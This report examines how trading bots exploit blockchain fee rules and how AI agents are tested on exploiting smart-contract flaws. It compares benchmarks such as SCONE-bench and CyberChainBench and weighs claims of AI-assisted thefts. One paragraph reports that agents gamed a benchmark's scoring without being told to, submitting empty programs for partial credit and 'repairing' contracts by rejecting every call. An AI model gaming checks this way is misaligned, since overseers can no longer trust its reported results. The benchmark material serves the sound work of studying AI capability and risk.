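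Scanning bots sent slightly more failed attempts in the weeks after the Flashblocks change than in the weeks before it (70.5 million versus 68.4 million), because the bots still active each sent over four times as many as before. Flashblocks penalized heavy transactions but did not penalize sending them often. The share of gas spent on scanning fell more clearly later, when a few extremely active bots stopped or scaled back.

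The number of scanning bots was already dropping in June, after a boom in tokens linked to AI agents, and Base had cut its capacity on June 18. The number still fell from 387 to 112 in a narrower comparison that begins after that cut, so Flashblocks probably caused much of the decline.

Wu and Öz found that before Flashblocks, failed attempts accounted for more than 60 percent of the priority fees, or tips, that arbitrage bots paid the sequencer each week. Afterward, the share was roughly 40 to 45 percent.

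### Two new tokens, September 2025

Scanning bots surged briefly in September, after the launch of two tokens, MIRROR and AVNT. Their number had been 30 to 50 a week over the summer. It reached 220 in the week of September 14 and fell to 62 two weeks later. Of the 504 scanning bots active during the four-week surge, 464 appeared at no other time in the study, and most were active for only one week.

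The two tokens accounted for half of the scanning bots' trading volume in those weeks. New tokens bring new pools and irregular trading, and nobody has yet mapped the profitable routes between the pools. This gives a bot that tries many routes an advantage over one that needs to know its route in advance. Once the routes were familiar, targeted bots took the largest share of the trade in both tokens.

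During the surge, scanning bots made 147 million failed attempts, 72 percent of them from the short-lived newcomers. Even so, failures did not regain their earlier share of priority fees. Base introduced a limit on the size of single transactions on September 17, so the market may not be the only reason the surge ended.

### A minimum fee, from December 2025

Base had let fees fall almost to zero when blocks had spare room. On December 4, 2025, it set a minimum fee of 0.0002 gwei per unit of gas, and by late February it had raised the minimum in four steps to 0.005 gwei. A typical scanning attempt in Wu and Öz's data used about 277,000 units of gas. At the 0.005 gwei minimum and a price of $3,000 per ETH, that attempt would cost less than half a cent. Someone making one trade would hardly notice this fee, but a bot that fails 192 times for each success pays it 193 times for each successful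 trade.

Wang and colleagues compared gas use over equally long periods before and after each step. They counted contracts that probed repeatedly but rarely traded, including those looking for loans to liquidate.

| New minimum fee | Gas used by searching bots | All other gas |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 gwei (early December) | −40% | +9% |
| 0.0005 gwei (mid-December) | −55% | +19% |
| 0.001 gwei (late January) | +104% | −6% |
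| 0.002 gwei (early February) | +48% | −6% |
| 0.005 gwei (late February) | −20% | −3% |

The middle steps coincided with a burst of trading opportunities, so the higher fee was not the only influence. Over the whole period, searching bots' share of gas fell from 27 percent to around 10 percent, and from March to June 2026 it was mostly below 10 percent. The earlier cut in capacity was less selective, reducing the bots' gas use by 34 percent but everyone else's by 24 percent.

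Targeted bots gained share again, reaching 71 percent of active arbitrage bots by the end of February, while scanning bots fell from 22 to 8 percent. Unlike Flashblocks, the fee selected for scanning bots whose occasional successes were large enough to pay for their failures. Those that remained read no fewer pools than before, and some still failed very often.

The effect on revenue is less clear. The median priority fee on scanning bots' successful trades rose almost sixfold, but Wu and Öz had only one week of data after the final step, and they did not count the minimum fee, which also goes to the sequencer. In the model, a higher minimum reduces the operator's revenue very little. If an attempt at the $1 gap costs ten cents instead of one, bots send 9 attempts instead of 99, and the total they pay falls only from 99 cents to 90.

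Arbitrum's experience suggests that fees alone are not a reliable way to limit searching. Solmaz and colleagues had suggested that its minimum fee of 0.01 gwei, short blocks and first-come, first-served ordering helped explain why it had so little searching. From September 2025, however, searching bots used a larger share of gas on Arbitrum than on Base on most days. After Arbitrum doubled its minimum fee in January 2026, the bots' share went from 21.5 percent over the previous 90 days to 20 percent over the next 90.

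### Solana's failed transactions

Researchers first documented this kind of searching on Solana, a separate blockchain with low fees and no public mempool. According to CoinDesk's *Solana’s Spam Problems Persist Despite Tech Improvements, MEV Researchers Say* (2023), the infrastructure company Jito Labs found that failed trades were wasting most of the network's computing capacity. Helius' *Solana MEV* explains that Jito's auction takes bids off the chain to reduce spam, so Jito had an interest in the problem.

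The best independent measurement comes from *Why Does My Transaction Fail?* (Zheng, Wan and colleagues, 2025), which covers 2.9 billion transactions from August 2023 to July 2024, excluding the votes that validators send to run the network. Of these transactions, 1.51 billion, or 52 percent, failed. The failure rate for accounts identified as bots was 58 percent. A price or profit that fell short of the sender's condition was among the most common reasons for failure.

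A failure rate only roughly measures how much searching goes on. It includes people's trades that missed their price limit, and it leaves out searches that end without an error, which the ledger records as successful transactions. On Base, such searches made up 96 percent of the failed attempts in Wu and Öz's data.

### Who pays for the searching

These attempts raise fees or delay transactions for other users when blocks are full. Users lose little if there is room, but every computer that keeps a copy of the chain still has to process and store the attempts. A full archive of Base takes up 9 terabytes, according to Pahari and colleagues, compared with 3.5 for Ethereum, which is eight years older, though ordinary activity accounts for much of Base's archive. Wang and colleagues report that Etherscan, a widely used service for looking up blockchain records, ended free access to its Base data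 feed because of the cost of handling so many transactions.

The sequencer, however, collects fees from failed transactions as well as successful ones. In Wang and colleagues' model, spam never lowers a block producer's revenue and can raise it. Base still raised its minimum fee and named spam as the reason, which is good evidence that its designers had not wanted low fees to be used this way.

Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling*, published in June 2025, argued that spam had become an economic limit on how far blockchains can grow, and proposed a new kind of auction to address it. The model supports a milder conclusion, that as demand and capacity grow together, the bots' share of gas rises at first and then levels off, so users still get part of each increase in capacity. Encrypting pending transactions, a proposed defence against sandwich attacks, could make spam worse, because bots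 that see less of the pending activity have more reason to send transactions on a guess.

Flashbots also reported that two searchers were behind more than 80 percent of the spam on Base. This seems to conflict with *There Will Be Spam*, in which the five largest trial-based arbitrage bots on Base sent only about 15 percent of the arbitrage attempts that changed nothing. The gap may exist because the figures cover different periods and because one searcher can run many bots. Solmaz and colleagues found 50 contracts on Base with identical code.

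### Whether the failures buy better prices

Supporters of these bots reply that arbitrage keeps prices in line across exchanges. The bots also depend on users' trades to create the price gaps. Solmaz and colleagues found that, on all three rollups, arbitrage trades increased on days when other people traded more.

This is a good defence of the successful trades, but it applies to few of the failures. When 99 attempts target the same price gap, one corrects the price and the other 98 add nothing. Targeted and checking bots made 77 percent of the arbitrages on Base but accounted for only 5 percent of the failed attempts. In the narrower comparison around Flashblocks, average weekly arbitrages rose slightly, from about 509,000 to 534,000, even as most scanning bots disappeared.

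The defence is stronger for new tokens, where scanning bots were unusually active before the routes became familiar. Without the bots, price gaps in those first weeks might have lasted longer. Wu and Öz measured the number and value of trades but not the size or duration of the price gaps, so the benefit to users remains unknown.

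## AI agents that find and exploit contract flaws

The scanning bots on fast chains look for kinds of trades that their owners already understand. Finding and exploiting a new flaw in a contract requires reading the code, noticing where it departs from its designers' intentions, and writing a series of calls that profits from the difference. Until recently this was work for skilled people. AI agents, programs in which a language model plans steps and uses software tools, can now do it too, although nearly all the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told them to.

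### Two exploits devised by people

In February 2020, attackers made about $350,000 from bZx, a platform for lending and for trading with borrowed money, and about $635,000 more three days later. Both attacks began with a flash loan, which Ethereum cancels unless the borrower repays it within the same transaction. The lender therefore needs no collateral and can offer everything it holds to a stranger. By September 2020, Aave, the largest flash lender, had more than $1 billion available for a fee of 0.09 percent.

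In *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2020) counted 5,616 flash loans from Aave in about eight months, mainly for the ordinary purposes of arbitrage and liquidation. In one, a trader borrowed about $2 million, exchanged it through two pools and made $16,182. Flash loans also let attackers move a market without being rich.

In the first bZx attack, the platform used its lenders' money to buy a token at about three times the market price, and the attacker sold the same token into the distorted market. A check in the platform's code should have blocked the trade but did not run properly. In the second attack, the attacker pushed up an exchange price that bZx used to value collateral, and borrowed more than the collateral was worth. Eisenberg later did much the same to Mango Markets.

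Both attackers took less than they could have. Qin and colleagues kept each attack's sequence of steps and had a computer search for better amounts. The best ones would have brought in $829,500 and $1.1 million, or about 2.4 and 1.7 times what the attackers got. The search took less than 13 milliseconds, though the researchers then had to adjust the results by hand on a private copy of the blockchain. A person still had to devise the attack before a computer could improve it.

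The paper suggests two signs of a malicious flash loan: the attacker benefits from a distortion created within the transaction, and other people lose money as a result. The bZx attacks show both. A sandwich attack comes close, since the bot distorts a price and the trader loses money. The two signs therefore don't distinguish theft from what some bots do thousands of times a day.

Most recorded exploits are much smaller than the famous ones. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compiles 541 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in which attackers made about $1.1 billion. The median was $49,000, and a single attack accounted for $513 million, nearly half of the total. The cases come from DeFiHackLabs, a community collection of past exploits rewritten as programs that anyone can run. A 2025 article in the AI Incident Database reports that about $11.74 billion has been stolen since 2017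 from decentralized finance (DeFi), the financial services run by smart contracts. The totals may differ partly because DeFiHackLabs includes only attacks that someone has been able to reproduce.

### SCONE-bench, December 2025

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes A1, a system that uses a language model to generate working exploits. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published a larger test, SCONE-bench. They did the work through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and a fellowship at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

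SCONE-bench contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025, also drawn from DeFiHackLabs. For each one, the agent worked on a private copy of the blockchain, frozen at a chosen block, so no attempt touched a live blockchain. The agent received the contract's source code and balances, tools for writing and running programs, software that finds the best route for exchanging one token for another, and a million units of the chain's currency. It had an hour to find a flaw and write a program to exploit it for profit.

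The agents were following instructions, so the results show what they can do when asked and nothing about what they would do unasked.

An attempt passed if the agent's balance rose by at least 0.1 ETH, or 0.1 BNB on BNB Smart Chain. This minimum prevented agents from passing with a tiny arbitrage between two exchanges, which requires no flaw in the target contract. A large enough arbitrage would presumably still have passed, because the test checked only the final balance, as a sandwich bot's trial run does.

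Ten models with eight attempts each exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, or 51 percent, for a simulated $550.1 million. Some of the models had probably read about these attacks in their training data, so Xiao and colleagues looked separately at contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. There were 34 of these, according to CyberInsider. Together, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 exploited 19 of them, for a maximum of $4.6 million. Opus 4.5, whose training data ran later, exploited 13 of the 20 contracts that were new to it, for $3.7 million.

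Two contracts account for 92 percent of the $4.6 million. The other 17 were worth about $370,000 together, or some $22,000 each. On one of the two large contracts, Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, about 95 percent of its total, and GPT-5 took $1.12 million. Both found the flaw, but Opus 4.5 then looked for every pool the flaw exposed, while GPT-5 left two thirds of the money behind. The bZx attackers had also left some of the available money behind.

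The researchers also estimated that exploit revenue had doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year. Two contracts account for so much of the money that the estimate depends heavily on when a model first exploited them. The share of contracts exploited is steadier evidence of progress, and it rose from 2 percent to 56 percent in the same year.

Xiao and colleagues concluded that AI agents could have carried out more than half of 2025's blockchain exploits on their own. That conclusion goes further than their test supports, because the test left out thefts that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people. The researchers also chose the vulnerable contracts beforehand, whereas a real attacker has to find them among millions.

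### Paying to search contracts with no known flaw

To measure the cost of that search, the researchers started with the 9.4 million contracts deployed on BNB Smart Chain between April and October 2025. They narrowed these to 2,849 tokens with published source code, recent trading and at least $1,000 available on exchanges. None had a reported flaw. On October 3, 2025, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 each examined copies of all 2,849, and each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation. GPT-5's run cost $3,476.

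A search like this pays if

p · v > c

where p is the share of contracts with a flaw the agent can exploit, v is the average amount it can take from one, and c is the cost of examining a contract. Here p was 2 in 2,849 and c was $1.22, so the average flaw had to be worth more than $1,738. The two flaws averaged $1,847, which left a profit of $109 each. If the cost per contract fell by two thirds, flaws worth $580 would be enough.

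The cost had been falling at about that rate, since the text a model had to process for one successful exploit fell by roughly two thirds to 70 percent across four generations of Claude models. An attacker could also save money by choosing targets more carefully. But the $3,476 covers only model fees, and leaves out people's time, transaction fees, and any profit a bot might take by copying the exploit before it is included in a block.

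Rivals would also have reduced the earnings, because several parties searching the same contracts can't all collect the same $3,694, just as 99 bots chasing one price gap on Base can't all profit from it. While the researchers were arranging to rescue the money exposed by one flaw, an anonymous person found the flaw independently, recovered the funds and returned them to their owners. An attacker used the other flaw to take about $1,000 four days after the agents discovered it. The researchers had found no way to contact that contract's developer.

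### Conflicting results in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released EVMbench, a benchmark of 120 flaws that human auditors had found in 40 projects. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports that the best agent found 45.6 percent of the flaws and exploited 72.2 percent of a selected group. EVMbench's creators concluded that the main difficulty was finding flaws and that exploiting them was comparatively easy.

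Peng and colleagues got the opposite result on 22 real thefts that occurred after the release of every model they tested. The best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases for which it had a valid result. Five agents each tried to exploit all 22, and all 110 attempts failed. Two months later, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had exploited all 12 contracts in an updated SCONE-bench. The model took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

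| Test of exploitation | Incidents | Help and time given | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, December 2025 | 34 | source code, starting money, eight attempts of an hour | 19 exploited, by three models together |
| Peng and colleagues, March 2026 | 22 | copy of the chain, no hints, six hours | none exploited |
| Cheng and colleagues, May 2026 | 12 | as in SCONE-bench, eight attempts | 12 exploited |
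| Huang and colleagues, June 2026 | 200 | type of flaw and where it was, 30 minutes | 43.7% of the real attacker's profit on average |

Better models can't explain the whole difference in results. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the agents that failed on all 22 thefts, while the older Opus 4.5 had succeeded on 13 of 20 in SCONE-bench. The set-up probably mattered more. SCONE-bench's agents began with plenty of money and had eight attempts. Agents in the March test had to raise the money for an attack themselves, and many could not link the permissions, flash loans and trades they needed. The two tests also used different thefts. The 110 failures therefore show how demanding a test can be, but they are poor evidence of a lasting limit on what agents can do.

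The perfect score in May should also be treated with caution, because it covers only 12 cases and Anthropic was testing its own model. One of the 12 was Truebit, a protocol from which a real attacker took $26 million in January 2026, so it probably accounts for most of the $35 million. Newer models have come out since, so even these results are likely out of date.

The June test measured a narrower skill, because Huang and colleagues told each agent which function was flawed and how. GPT-5.5 then took a simulated $57.4 million from 200 contracts at a cost of $2.39 per contract, or $478 in all. DeepSeek V4 Pro took $44.7 million at 37 cents per contract. GPT-5 had spent $1,738 per flaw in the 2025 scan. The difference suggests that attackers spend most of their money examining contracts that yield nothing.

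Some of the models may have scored higher on cases that appeared in their training data. Opus 4.7's average exploitation score fell from 44.9 percent on older cases to 38.8 percent on cases from 2025 onwards, which Huang and colleagues treat as new to every model. But Cheng and colleagues counted only exploits from January 2026 onwards as new to all of Anthropic's models, including Opus 4.7. Its training data may therefore include many of the 2025 cases, and the drop on cases it had not seen could be larger.

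During the development of *CyberChainBench*, agents also exploited the scoring, though nobody had told them to. An early version gave partial credit for any attack program that compiled, so agents submitted empty programs. When the task was to repair a contract, agents blocked the attack by making the function reject every call, including legitimate ones. The researchers removed the credit for compiling and began checking that ordinary transactions still worked. In the final version, Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs blocked 98.9 percent of the attacks, but only 1.1 percent of the repairs also let ordinary users through.

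### Evidence of AI use in the thefts of 2026

The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis reported that thieves took $36.7 million from four contracts whose developers had not published the source code. Anyone can read such a contract's machine instructions on the ledger, and a program called a decompiler turns them into something like source code. Digital Money Box's *Crypto Hackers Drain Over $36M From Protocols Using Unverified Contracts* explains that AI systems can then search the result for errors. AI could have helped the thieves this way, but that isn't evidence that they used it. The four thefts made up less than 4 percent of the more than $1 billion that Chainalysis counted as stolen in the same six months.

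Truebit appears to be one of the four, and would account for about 70 percent of the $36.7 million. According to BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says*, the attacker's address had taken 5 ETH from a smaller protocol 12 days earlier, and Chainalysis concluded that the attacker was "methodically searching for vulnerabilities". A patient person with a decompiler could also have done this, so the pattern doesn't establish that the attacker used AI.

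DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars* quotes Gabi Urrutia of the security firm Halborn, who considers Truebit a likely case of AI-assisted theft because the code was old and neglected. Nobody has confirmed this, according to the article. Cheng and colleagues' results are some evidence against an AI acting alone. Of the Anthropic models they tested, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 could exploit Truebit in eight attempts, and neither was publicly available at the time of the theft. The attacker could still have used AI for part of the work, chosen another company's model, or made more attempts.

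Stephen Ajayi of Hacken, another security firm, told DL News that attackers were making identical attempts on many contracts at once and probing thousands within minutes. Ajayi called this "consistent with AI-driven automation", but it is equally consistent with ordinary automation. The scanning bots on Base also sent the same call repeatedly, which doesn't require a language model.

The broadest claim comes from Immunefi, which runs programmes that pay people to report flaws. A headline in an article republished by the crypto exchange LCX attributes to Immunefi's chief executive the view that AI models led to a "vulnerability apocalypse". The number of flaws people discover can rise at a different rate from the number thieves exploit. Showing that AI caused a rise in thefts would also require ruling out other causes, such as more money sitting in contracts or more contracts to attack.

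The best indirect support for a causal link is a shift toward smaller victims. The audit firm zkSecurity says that exploits of smaller projects are growing exponentially, and Urrutia argues that attackers can now profit from targets too small for anyone to defend. Cheaper searching should have this effect because it makes less valuable flaws worth finding. But better conventional tools would produce the same pattern, and neither firm gives a count that distinguishes the two explanations.

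Nearly everyone quoted on the subject has a commercial interest in it, since customers who fear AI attackers are more likely to buy protection. Halborn, Hacken and zkSecurity sell audits or related services, Immunefi earns money from bug reports, and Chainalysis sells tools for tracing stolen funds. Their impressions are still useful because they see more attacks than anyone else.

People who repeat these inferences can end up stating them as fact. The OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Cause Massive Losses in DeFi Sector* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, states that AI tools enabled attackers to exploit DeFi protocols, "leading to over $1.1 billion in losses in the past year". The amount is so large that it looks like a total for all DeFi thefts, including those that didn't involve AI. A notice on the page warns readers not to treat the entry as the OECD's official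 view.

*AI Hacking Incidents*, a public register of cyberattacks, applies a more useful standard. It lists an attack as confirmed only if the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator says that the attacker used AI and has evidence such as recovered prompts or the company's own records. An inference from traces such as AI-written code counts as strong evidence, and weaker evidence counts as suspicion. Of 289 attacks of all kinds up to November 17, 2026, 146 were rated as confirmed, 110 as having strong evidence and 33 as suspected. By these criteria, the public evidence on Truebit would support suspicion at most.

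Some thieves are almost certainly using AI to attack contracts, since its use in other cyberattacks is well documented and the money in contracts is easy to reach. It is unknown how much of the $1 billion thieves took was stolen with AI's help. The best evidence would be AI companies' records of customers' requests, but an attacker who runs an open model on their own computer leaves no such record.

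### Scanning by defenders

Gerrit Hall, co-founder of the contract security company Firepan, told people to stop using DeFi, saying AI coding agents had made it too dangerous. Gizmodo reports that the founders of Uniswap and Aave, whose businesses depend on people using DeFi, replied to similar warnings that the same tools help defenders. In one early example, Octane Security, which sells AI-based scanning, found a serious flaw in Nethermind, one of the programs that run Ethereum's nodes.

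Defenders have one economic advantage. At the prices of the 2025 scan, an attacker spent $1,738 to find each flaw, because most contracts yielded nothing. A developer has only their own contract to check and could run the same agent on it for $1.22 before anyone deposits money. Urrutia recommends repeating the scan whenever a better model comes out, instead of relying on a single audit.

A scan that finds nothing does not mean a contract is safe. The best agent that Peng and colleagues tested on EVMbench's flaws missed more than half of them. Such tests also count the flaws an agent finds without penalizing false alarms, which take up a defender's time. zkSecurity says programmes that pay for bug reports are already filling with a mixture of valuable findings, duplicates and "AI slop". Peng and colleagues recommend using agents for a first pass and people for the rest of the review. One of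 the three works at BlockSec, a firm that sells such reviews, but the missed flaws still support the advice.

*CyberChainBench* suggests that repairing a flaw is harder to automate than exploiting it. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.7 percent for exploitation, but only 23.4 percent of its repairs stopped the attack without breaking the contract for ordinary users. By contrast, an older model tested on *EVMbench* fixed 90.2 percent of flaws once they had been identified. *CyberChainBench* used a stricter test that replayed real transactions from the ledger, so its figure is probably the better guide for contracts already in use.

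Many contracts can't be repaired. Of the 541 that Huang and colleagues collected, only 153 let the owner replace the code after installing it. For the rest, a warning helps only if somebody can pause the contract or move the money before an attack. Bruce Schneier, in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, takes the SCONE-bench results as support for an older objection to smart contracts, that having people involved in a process is a security feature. A bank employee, for example, can hold a suspicious payment for a day. K3 Capital could pause its vault, but the money was gone before it acted.

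## What the cases share and where they differ

In each of the eight cases, code accepted something that its designers or users had not planned for, and somebody profited from the difference.

| Case | What people assumed | What the code permitted | What the optimizer did | Who paid | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee wars, 2017–2019 | Fees would ration space in blocks | Endless replacement bids, refunds for stockpiled data | Outbid rivals, stockpiled refunds | Losing bots, other users | Sealed auctions, smaller refunds |
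| MakerDAO, 2020 | Several keepers would bid on each lot | A lone bid of zero | Bid zero | Borrowers, MKR holders | Longer auctions, then falling-price auctions |
| Copying bots | Whoever found the money would collect it | The same call from any account | Copied any transaction that paid | Finders, rescuers, thieves | Private submission, agreed rewards for returns |
| Sandwich attacks | A price limit would protect the trader | Any price within the limit | Pushed the price close to the limit | Traders | Hidden orders, tighter limits |
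| Private channels, since 2021 | Sealed bids would cut waste and open up the market | Exclusive deals | Searchers teamed up with builders | Smaller searchers, some users | Builders to become part of the protocol |
| Traps for bots | A profitable trial run meant a safe trade | False transfer reports, reordered bundles, leftover permissions | Trap setters offered trades that passed the bots' tests | Bot owners | An acquittal, few known repairs |
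| Fast chains | Low fees would serve ordinary users | Almost free failures | Sent attempts until one found a trade | Node operators, users of full blocks | Smaller block slices, minimum fees |
| AI agents | Contracts did what their developers meant | Calls that took other people's money | Found and exploited flaws, mostly in tests | Depositors, in real thefts | More scanning by defenders |

Some of the eight observations overlap. The rows on sandwich attacks, private channels and traps mostly concern the same kind of bot on the same network, so a pattern that appears in all three has less support than it would from three independent observations.

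### Four patterns and their exceptions

| Case | A limit becomes a target | An assumed competitor is absent | A fix moves the activity | The optimizer becomes prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee wars | partly | only in Fomo3D | partly | no |
| MakerDAO | no | yes | no sign | no |
| Copying bots | no | no | partly | yes |
| Sandwich attacks | yes | no | partly | yes |
| Private channels | partly | partly | partly | yes |
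| Traps for bots | partly | no | unknown | yes |
| Fast chains | no | no | partly | no |
| AI agents | partly | no | too early | no known case |

A limit becomes a target when an adversary can use it to work out how far to push. Sandwich attacks fit this description exactly, and *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory* (2022) notes that they generally become more profitable as the victim's slippage tolerance rises. Other cases fit more loosely. Bots in the fee wars settled near the smallest raise that nodes would pass along, and validators delay their blocks towards the voting deadline. MakerDAO is the clearest exception, because its collateral sold for nothing when there was no minimum price. Traders are also safer with a price limit, as long as people who can move the price don't see it.

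The absence of competitors is the least general of the four patterns. It explains MakerDAO's losses, but copying bots and scanning bots had too many rivals. Competition protects people only if the winning bid goes to them. A higher bid in a MakerDAO auction goes towards the borrower's debt, but a sandwich bot pays its bid to builders and validators, so more competition between sandwich bots doesn't help the victim.

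Competition among searchers can protect some trades sent through private channels, but not all. Services such as MEVBlocker show private trades to searchers looking for arbitrage, and a rival's arbitrage can wipe out a sandwich bot's profit. Heimbach and colleagues examined 31,259 private trades that bots had sandwiched and found that 62 percent offered rivals no profitable arbitrage. Most of those trades involved a token with only one active pool. Sarenche and Liu describe a similar split in the wider market, where searchers compete for some opportunities while the same few repeatedly take others.

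Heimbach and colleagues also provide the best test of whether fixes move the activity elsewhere. They looked for sandwich attacks on six networks where private submission or ordering rules were supposed to limit them. Over three years, Solana had 28.0 million, Tron 38,567, Ethereum 30,607 and Base 1,889. They found no persistent attackers on Arbitrum or Monad. Tron processes transactions in order of arrival, so bots there apparently raced to arrive first. On Base, one burst of attacks coincided with a software fault that leaked pending transactions.

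On Ethereum, though, only a small part of the activity moved. In the same data, attacks on public orders outnumbered attacks on private ones by almost 60 to 1. Counts by Mancino and Rezzoli for November and December 2024 give a rough comparison of the risk. Bots sandwiched about one public exchange trade in 30, but only one private trade in 2,800, or one in 440 counting every private trade that the underlying dataset labels a victim. Many private trades come from professionals whom a bot could hardly sandwich, which makes private channels look safer in this comparison, but that effect would have to be large to explain the whole difference.

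Attacks on Solana became less frequent and changed form. They averaged 41,063 a day until January 2025 and 20,663 after the last wave of validator delistings that October. As attacks linked to particular validators became less prominent, the victims became concentrated among users of particular applications. Some fixes seem to have ended a practice outright. Nobody has documented a successor to GasToken since the refunds shrank, or another run of zero-price sales at MakerDAO. Heimbach and colleagues caution that such counts record what attackers currently do, not what they could do.

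Optimizers were themselves exploited when they exposed a profitable transaction to strangers or trusted strangers' code with their money. This happened to thieves whose transactions were copied and to sandwich bots that were caught in traps. It didn't happen to the bidders who won MakerDAO's auctions with bids of zero, who kept what they won, or to the scanning bots, most of which lose money to fees without anyone tricking them.

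### People, programs and turnover

People devised most of the strategies in these cases, including GasToken, the Fomo3D win, the bZx attacks and all three traps. Programs then carried them out, often after calculating the best amounts.

An attempt to automate the inventive part has had modest results so far. In *EVAGE*, Wen, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research papers on MEV and had the agents write bots and test them on past blocks. The agents produced five variants that the researchers call novel. Each variant took a known strategy and searched more widely for the best amount, without adding a new sequence of actions, and at least one earned less than the original on one type of exchange. The revenue figures are upper limits, because the tests gave the bots unlimited capital and no rivals. The researchers used the agents only to write code beforehand, since language models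 are too slow to make decisions in live trading.

Other strategies came from a bot's own search. Scanning bots choose among many routes while their transactions run, but their owners had already set them to look for arbitrage. The generalized front-runner comes closest to finding strategies that nobody wrote for it, though someone else must devise each transaction it copies.

A strategy can also spread without any bot switching to it, if the bots that use other strategies leave. The best evidence comes from Base, where most scanning bots disappeared after Flashblocks was introduced. Wu and Öz found that 120 of the 157 scanning bots active in the four weeks after the change were new. Among bots of all types that were active both before and after the change, 167 of 174 stayed the same type, so the market shifted towards planned trades mainly because bots left.

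The bots' owners may still have learned. Wu and Öz identified bots by their addresses, and they point out that an owner who rewrites a bot will probably install it at a new address, which would look like one bot leaving and another entering. Something similar happened on Ethereum, where seven bots specialized in sandwiching private trades. Six of them took over from one another in turn, each change happening within a week, and similarities in their code and installation history suggest that one operator ran all seven. Turnover among bots may therefore result from people revising their programs.

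### How much production bots learn

Bot owners keep their code private, so there is little public evidence about how much the bots learn. Seoev, Belousov and colleagues give the most direct account in *The Origins of MEV* (2026). Some of them work at MEV-X, a company affiliated with searcher bots on Polygon, a low-cost network that runs the same kind of contracts as Ethereum. They write that searchers in competitive markets use lightweight machine-learning models to spot transactions that create opportunities, but they don't estimate how many do.

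The model has two neural networks. One summarizes the current state of the exchange pools, and the other uses that summary to predict what an arbitrage route would earn. The researchers trained the model on historical data by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. The reward was a trade's profit minus fees and bids. In live use, the model must assess each candidate route in under ten milliseconds.

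*The Origins of MEV* reports that the bot correctly identified the transaction behind an opportunity 94.2 percent of the time. That figure covers only the 38.4 percent of cases for which the bot had data, and the correct answers were determined partly from bots' own choices. Outsiders can't check the result because the company's logs are secret.

*The Bidding Games* (Seoev, Gremyachikh and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping group of researchers, describes a more conventional bot. It finds routes and amounts by simulation and numerical optimization, then bids a fixed fraction of the expected profit. The researchers used reinforcement learning only to choose a better fraction for each auction. In a replay of past Polygon auctions, the trained agent earned 43 percent more than the market leader had. The researchers assumed that rivals would not react to the new bidder, and they had to estimate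 rival bids in auctions the leader had won because losing bids are not public.

The two accounts are compatible if the group's bots moved from fixed rules to learned models between 2025 and 2026, though neither paper reports this change. *The Bidding Games* also shows how a market can adapt while each bot stays the same. One searcher's newer addresses bid a larger share of the profit, on average, than its older ones. The owner could have caused this by choosing a higher constant for each new address.

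Other work on learning concentrates on bidding too. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that AI is starting to help optimize bids once a bot has identified an opportunity. Its examples include models that predict the winning bid from past Flashbots auctions or how long an auction will last. These are research systems, and the survey doesn't report how many working bots use anything similar. Production bots probably learn to price and select familiar trades. There is no public evidence that one has learned a new kind of strategy, although an owner whose bot had done so would have good reason to keep it secret.

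### How far "natural experiment" fits

A natural experiment in the strict sense needs a good record, a dated change, and a way to separate the effect of that change from other causes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give a careful example in *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559*. They compared observations from before and after August 5, 2021, when Ethereum introduced the base fee, and tried to account for price swings, network instability and existing trends. Transactions waited less after the upgrade, but fees did not fall. MEV became a larger share of miners' revenue, mainly because the protocol now destroyed the base fee.

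The same upgrade also cut the refunds that GasToken exploited, so a study of bots around that date could confuse the effects of the two changes.

*Layer-2 Adoption and Ethereum Mainnet Congestion* (2025) estimates how the use of rollups affected Ethereum's fees across three upgrades. It does not control for variables that rollup use itself changes, because doing so would hide part of the effect. Similarly, a study of how a fee increase affects bots would miss much of the effect if it held the number of active bots constant.

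Both of these studies are about fees and congestion. Flashblocks is the closest equivalent for bot strategies, because it was introduced on a known date and the bots responded sharply. But the scanning bots were already declining. Smaller slices also left less room for heavy transactions and gave bots that planned their trades fresher information, and either effect could have contributed to the response. The planning bots' average success rate rose from 35.8 to 43.6 percent, which suggests that fresher information mattered, but Wu and Öz say their test can't separate the two effects. They also had no similar chain without Flashblocks for comparison, since Optimism, the closest match, has adopted them too.

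For some narrow questions, replaying blockchain transactions gives better evidence than a natural experiment. Seoev, Belousov and colleagues re-ran past Polygon transactions up to different points to see which one had created an arbitrage opportunity. The same transactions always produce the same result, so the profit available at each point can be calculated exactly. In one example, an ordinary trade created 32.58 MATIC (Polygon's currency) of profit, and two competing bots then used up part of it. In 96.7 percent of 2,526 arbitrages, a single transaction accounted for most of the opportunity. Because a replay leaves everyone else's transactions unchanged, it can show how one trade affected the next but not how bots would have behaved under different rules.

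Most of the evidence is weaker than this. Nobody assigned traders to private channels at random, so those who switched may have differed from those who didn't. Prices and rules often changed together. Two of Base's fee increases coincided with a burst of trading, and MakerDAO's failure was a single event in a market panic.

Much of the relevant activity also happens off the ledger. Heimbach and colleagues tried to find out how bots had learned about private trades, but 37 percent of the victims did not appear in any of the auction records they had. Even when those records show that a service exposed a trade, the trade may also have leaked some other way.

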